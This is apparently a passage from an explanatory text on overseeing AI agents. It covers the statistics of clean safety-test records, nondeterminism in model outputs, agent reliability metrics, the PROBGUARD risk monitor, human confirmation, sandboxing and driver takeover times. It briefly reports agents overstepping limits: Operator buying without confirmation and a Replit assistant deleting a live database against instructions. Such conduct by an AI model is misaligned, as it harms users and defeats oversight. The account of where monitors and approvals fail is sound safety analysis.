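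Recording the random events makes it easier to tell whether an earlier intervention would have prevented a catastrophe. If a simulator logs which "stop" commands failed, the investigator can repeat the run with the same failures and an earlier "stop", and see whether the agent still falls. Real random events, such as gusts of wind, can't be replayed this way.

### What a clean record shows

Safety tests often end without any failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is

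p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of runs a little. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned policies, 45 clean episodes show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. A single failure during testing raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence from about 3,000 to more than 4,700.

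Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a typical test, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance. Passing is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two rates is the true one. Kaur finds that tests are more efficient when they separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. If a test provoked harmful answers from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single pass would be about as strong evidence as 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts.

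Determinism reduces the number of tests only if there are few starting states, as in Giacobbe and Kroening's Atari tests. If an agent can start in millions of states, testers have to sample them and the 3/n bound applies again, although they never need to repeat a test from the same state.

A clean test record also limits the risk over fewer future attempts if the agent can keep its progress after a failure. In an example by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent fails all ten of its attempts at each of four milestones in a dangerous task. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the record supports the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never better at a milestone in real use than in the test.

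### When noise helps on balance

Noise that disrupts a harmful plan may also disrupt the attempt to stop it. Suppose a blocker recognises 90% of harmful plans but can send "stop" only at the last moment. The table shows how many harmful plans succeed with and without 25% stickiness. In the last column, the noise affects the agent's commands but not the blocker's.

| Type of plan | No noise | Stickiness for both | Stickiness for the agent only |
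|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, with 20 changes of action | 10% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Adapted to events as they happen | 10% | 32.5% | 10% |

Noise almost eliminates the memorised plans, even though it weakens the blocker. But it more than triples the success rate of the adaptable plans, to 32.5%, because they can work around the noise and the blocker's last-moment "stop" cannot. If the blocker could act five cells earlier, as in the corridor, that rate would fall back to about 10%, but the agent would earn fewer points.

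Randomness is most likely to help overall in a simulator, where accidents are harmless and designers can adjust the noise and record it. Outside a simulator, noise can help against plans that need exact timing and have to start over after every error, especially if the blocker's own commands stay reliable. It is likely to hurt more than it helps when the agent can adapt and accidents cause real harm. The blocker then needs a wider margin, and the overseer may need thousands of runs to find out whether it is wide enough.

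## Agents acting in the real world

A language-model agent repeatedly reads a screen, a file or the output of a tool, chooses an action, and reads the result. Its overseer has no map like the one for the corridor and has to deal with several kinds of randomness at once. The model may choose different actions given the same input, web pages may change, tools may fail, and other people may be working on the same files.

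### What can differ between two runs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software then draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. Reusing a random seed repeats the same draws, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random.

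Neither setting guarantees identical output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round each sum, a different order can produce slightly different totals. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several types of hardware and found it significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those close to 0 or 1.

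Engineers can remove this variation with "batch-invariant" software, which computes the same result for a request regardless of the other requests in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, although it makes the server slower. An overseer who rents a model from a provider may not have these options.

Web pages are harder to control. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a page changes while an agent is deciding what to do. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the link the agent has chosen, so the click lands on the advertisement. On one test page, the agent is allowed to spend up to $600 on a ticket and sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. All ten agents they tested failed on at least one type of change.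 Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Agents that selected a named element of the page often avoided this, because the click failed if the element was gone. But selecting the right button didn't help when the price beside it had changed.

Browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent thinks, so Jiang and colleagues monitor the page during that time and cancel the action if anything relevant changes. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from several seconds to about a tenth of a second. Suppose a page changes at random once every 30 seconds on average. The chance of a change is about 15% during five seconds of thinking, but 0.3% during the last tenth of a second. Over 1,000 clicks, about three changes would still go unnoticed, and the monitor would cancel about 150 clicks, alerting the user each time.

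An agent may act on information that someone else has since changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this problem for agents that read an inbox, calendar or shared folder in one step and act on it in a later one. When a tool fails, the agent may also not know whether its action took effect. If a payment request times out, an agent that tries again may pay the bill twice.

| Source of randomness | How to remove it in a test | In real use |
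|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | Zero temperature or a fixed seed, with batch-invariant software | The same, if the provider allows it |
| Changing web pages | Saved copies of the pages | Remains, but a last-moment check shortens the gap |
| Failing tools | Simulated tools that always work | Remains |
| Other people | A private copy of the files | Remains, unless the agent can lock the files |

### Removing the model's randomness

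If most of the variation in an agent's results came from the model, removing the model's randomness would make the agent far more predictable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks for agents. They ran each task three times and measured the agent's average success rate and how often it succeeded all three times. They then repeated the test on three small open models with zero temperature and batch-invariant software.

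| Model | Settings | Average success | Success in all three runs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Usual | 32.9% | 22.2% | 10.7 |
| Qwen | Deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% | 12.7 |
| OpenCUA | Usual | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1 |
| OpenCUA | Deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS | Usual | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10.1 |
| UI-TARS | Deterministic | 29.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 |

If the model and the computer both behaved identically every time, an agent would either always succeed at a task or always fail, and the last column would be zero. Deterministic settings reduced the difference only slightly for two models and increased it for Qwen. Most of the inconsistency therefore presumably came from outside the model, such as small differences in what was on the screen when the agent looked, which can change even a deterministic model's answer.

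The researchers also varied the environment directly by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock, none of which should affect the tasks. The share of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. For OpenAI's GPT-5 it fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and for Kimi K2.5 it hardly changed.

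Unclear instructions mattered more. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font, but the instructions didn't specify whether this applied to one document or all future ones. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria, GPT-5's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. They used the tasks' grading scripts to do this, so ordinary users could not expect quite the same gain. Still, part of what looks like randomness in an agent is a choice between reasonable readings of a request, and an overseer can remove it by asking the user what they meant.

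### Succeeding every time

Average success can hide how often an agent fails on repeated use. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In the tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, one agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. To estimate repeated success from a limited number of runs, they use

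Pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of runs of a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. An agent with the same 90% average might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth. It would then succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Such an agent would also be much easier to oversee, because a blocker would only have to learn which tasks to refuse.

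*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that capture such differences, covering consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety. For example, a task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)² for consistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64 in the long run. An agent that always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, but so does one that fails at everything, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent safe.

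The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and their results still varied from run to run. When the researchers made tools fail at random with probability 0.2, most models did nearly as well as before. Some models were more sensitive to rewording of the instructions than to these failures.

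An overseer who checks only the tasks on which an agent is unsure relies on the agent to tell its successes from its failures. Recent models estimate their average success rate better than older ones, but on the general research tasks they were no better at telling which attempts had succeeded. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence estimates its average correctly but gives no clue which tasks to check. The researchers also asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

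Safety has its own score, which is one minus the product of the probability of a rule violation and the average severity of violations. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average because good results on other measures could hide a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The safety score can also hide how serious an agent's violations are. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits serious violations in 1% both score 0.99. The separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents, but the more dangerous one looks better on frequency alone.

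In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Another language model judged the violations, which adds errors. Each model had 130 runs across 26 tasks. Even if none had contained a serious violation, the 3/n bound would still allow a rate of up to about 2%.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk while the agent is working. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

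The monitor first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, chosen by people who know the task. The facts here are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Three facts give at most eight states, and the designers remove any that are impossible.

The software then records the agent at work and counts how often each state follows each other state. This gives a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions, since the agent's usual choices are already part of the probabilities. To avoid treating a transition as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet, the software adds one to each count:

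P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k).

Here n(s, s′) is the number of times s′ followed s, n(s) is the number of recorded transitions from s, and k is the number of next states that the designers consider possible. If the software has recorded ten transitions from a state with three possible next states, a next state that has never followed it gets a probability of 1/13, or about 8%.

The monitor uses this chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ. For example, if the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, a monitor with θ = 0.9 intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt, which may lead the agent to change its plan. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves as usual, so it doesn't show whether an intervention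 would still work.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They built each chain from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
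| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. But a 14% rate of unsafe runs would be far too high if each one were a catastrophe, and even the strictest setting, which stopped most of the useful work, did not prevent them all.

The method was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor always gave a warning beforehand, at most 38.7 seconds ahead. That longest warning came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario, so it did no better than a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every journey. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

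How well the monitor works depends on which facts the designers include in the state. In the stove example, the state records whether the ten minutes are up, but not how many have passed. The monitor therefore calculates the same risk for an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago. More recorded runs wouldn't correct this, because the chain's states don't distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues solve the problem for traffic laws with deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. They acknowledge that a poor choice of facts can bias the predictions and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

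The experiments used 30 runs, too few for the guarantee to apply. Getting within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence would have required between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. For driving, even the smaller figures require leaving out the added counts, which gives any event absent from the recordings an estimated probability of zero.

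### Asking a person first

An overseer who can't predict which actions will cause harm can often tell which ones would be hard to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, a trade with a cancellation window is partly reversible, and a wire transfer is irreversible. An overseer can let the agent draft memos freely and reserve precautions for transfers.

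The most common precaution is to ask a person. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, but Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. A confirmation step fails if the agent decides when to ask and judges wrongly, so the system that carries out the purchase should require confirmation.

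People also stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But in a test with dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%, but if an agent proposed 20 such commands and the classifier's errors were independent, at least one would get through about 90% of the time.

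The same account reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, so they may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Hsu and colleagues recommend checking whether approvals are genuine. An institution can measure how long reviewers take and how often they reject proposals, and can occasionally insert a wrong but harmless one to see whether they notice.

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a purchase whose price has changed, because they see the price from when the agent asked. By the time they answer, a $500 ticket may cost $700. Operating systems avoid similar errors by combining the check and the action into one operation. A ticket seller could do the same by accepting an order "at no more than $600" and rejecting it if the price is higher. The price would be just as unpredictable, but a change could no longer make the agent overpay.

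### Waiting and undoing

Delaying an action gives evidence of a mistake time to appear. Suppose the sign that a payment is fraudulent arrives after a random, exponentially distributed time that averages one hour. Holding every payment for one hour would then catch 63% of the frauds, and three hours would catch 95%. A delay can't help if the evidence appears only after the payment has gone through.

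Waiting also makes the agent's information older. An order that was sensible at noon may be wrong at three o'clock, so the system has to check the relevant facts again when the delay ends. Some actions, such as entering a one-time password, must happen quickly.

A mistake need not be a catastrophe if the action can be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A company with a recent, tested backup loses some time and data from such a deletion. The overseer can then accept a higher risk and learn from the failure.

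However, restoring files from a backup doesn't undo the effects an error has already had elsewhere. Other people may have read the wrong data and acted on it, or a program may have emailed it to customers. Restoring yesterday's copy also erases everyone else's work since then. The more people and programs use the system, the sooner an error becomes irreversible, and the overseer can't predict exactly when. The restoration may also fail, just as "stop" sometimes does in the sticky corridor.

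### Rehearsing in a copy

An overseer can also let the agent try the whole task in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where its actions have no outside effects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of work because engineers have to configure each new capability.

The value of a successful rehearsal depends on whether the agent then repeats the same actions. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 2% of runs. If it rehearses once on a copy of the system without an error and then starts again on the real one, the chance of a wrong deletion is still 2%, because it may choose differently the second time. If the software instead records the rehearsed actions and replays them exactly, it adds no new wrong choices, but, like the Brute in Atari, it may fail as soon as the real system differs from the copy. It is safer to replay the actions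 one at a time, check before each that the real system still matches the copy, and stop if it doesn't.

Rehearsing many times shows how often the agent causes harm and what it does when events turn out differently, which is the information a shield lacks in the impossibility theorem. But the copy of the environment must include the events that can lead to harm. A sandbox with saved web pages, reliable tools and no other users will never show an agent paying twice after a timeout or overwriting a colleague's changes.

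Designers can add such events on purpose. Jiang and colleagues schedule changes to their test pages, and Rabanser and colleagues make tools fail. The overseer still has to know how often these events happen in reality and whether they occur together. If a network fault makes several tools fail at once, a test that breaks them one at a time will miss the worst case. Hsu and colleagues ask testers to state how closely the copy matches the real system, including its data, permissions, response times and failures.

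### How quickly drivers can take over

A software agent can usually wait for a person's answer, but a car has to keep reacting to traffic. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and asks the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of its abilities. Until then, the driver may be doing something else, such as watching a video.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers showed shorter average times, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The 2.72-second average is more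 than fifty times the delay that sharply increased crashes in the collision-monitor tests.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, because a minority take much longer than the rest. Suppose the average is 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about 0.2% of drivers would need more than seven seconds. If they followed a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of slow responses, about 1.8% would.

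Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning, but some studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found this too short. Suggested times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers need time to steer or brake after taking control. In the studies with suitable data, the suggested warning exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. But if the request comes very early, drivers may see no danger and treat it as a false alarm.

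Real cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two cars in situations where their steering systems let them drift out of their lane. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

Better software could recognise some of these situations sooner, but other drivers limit how early any car can give a warning. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* estimates the available time as

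(distance to the hazard − required safety distance) / speed.

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second with a safety distance of 40 metres, and a broken-down car is visible 250 metres ahead, the driver has seven seconds to take over. If another car swerves into the lane and stops 100 metres ahead, the driver has only two seconds, which is less than drivers take on average. A longer warning is impossible if nothing indicated that the other driver would swerve. The system in that paper compares the available time with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. If there isn't enough time, it strengthens the warning and starts braking or stabilising the car itself.
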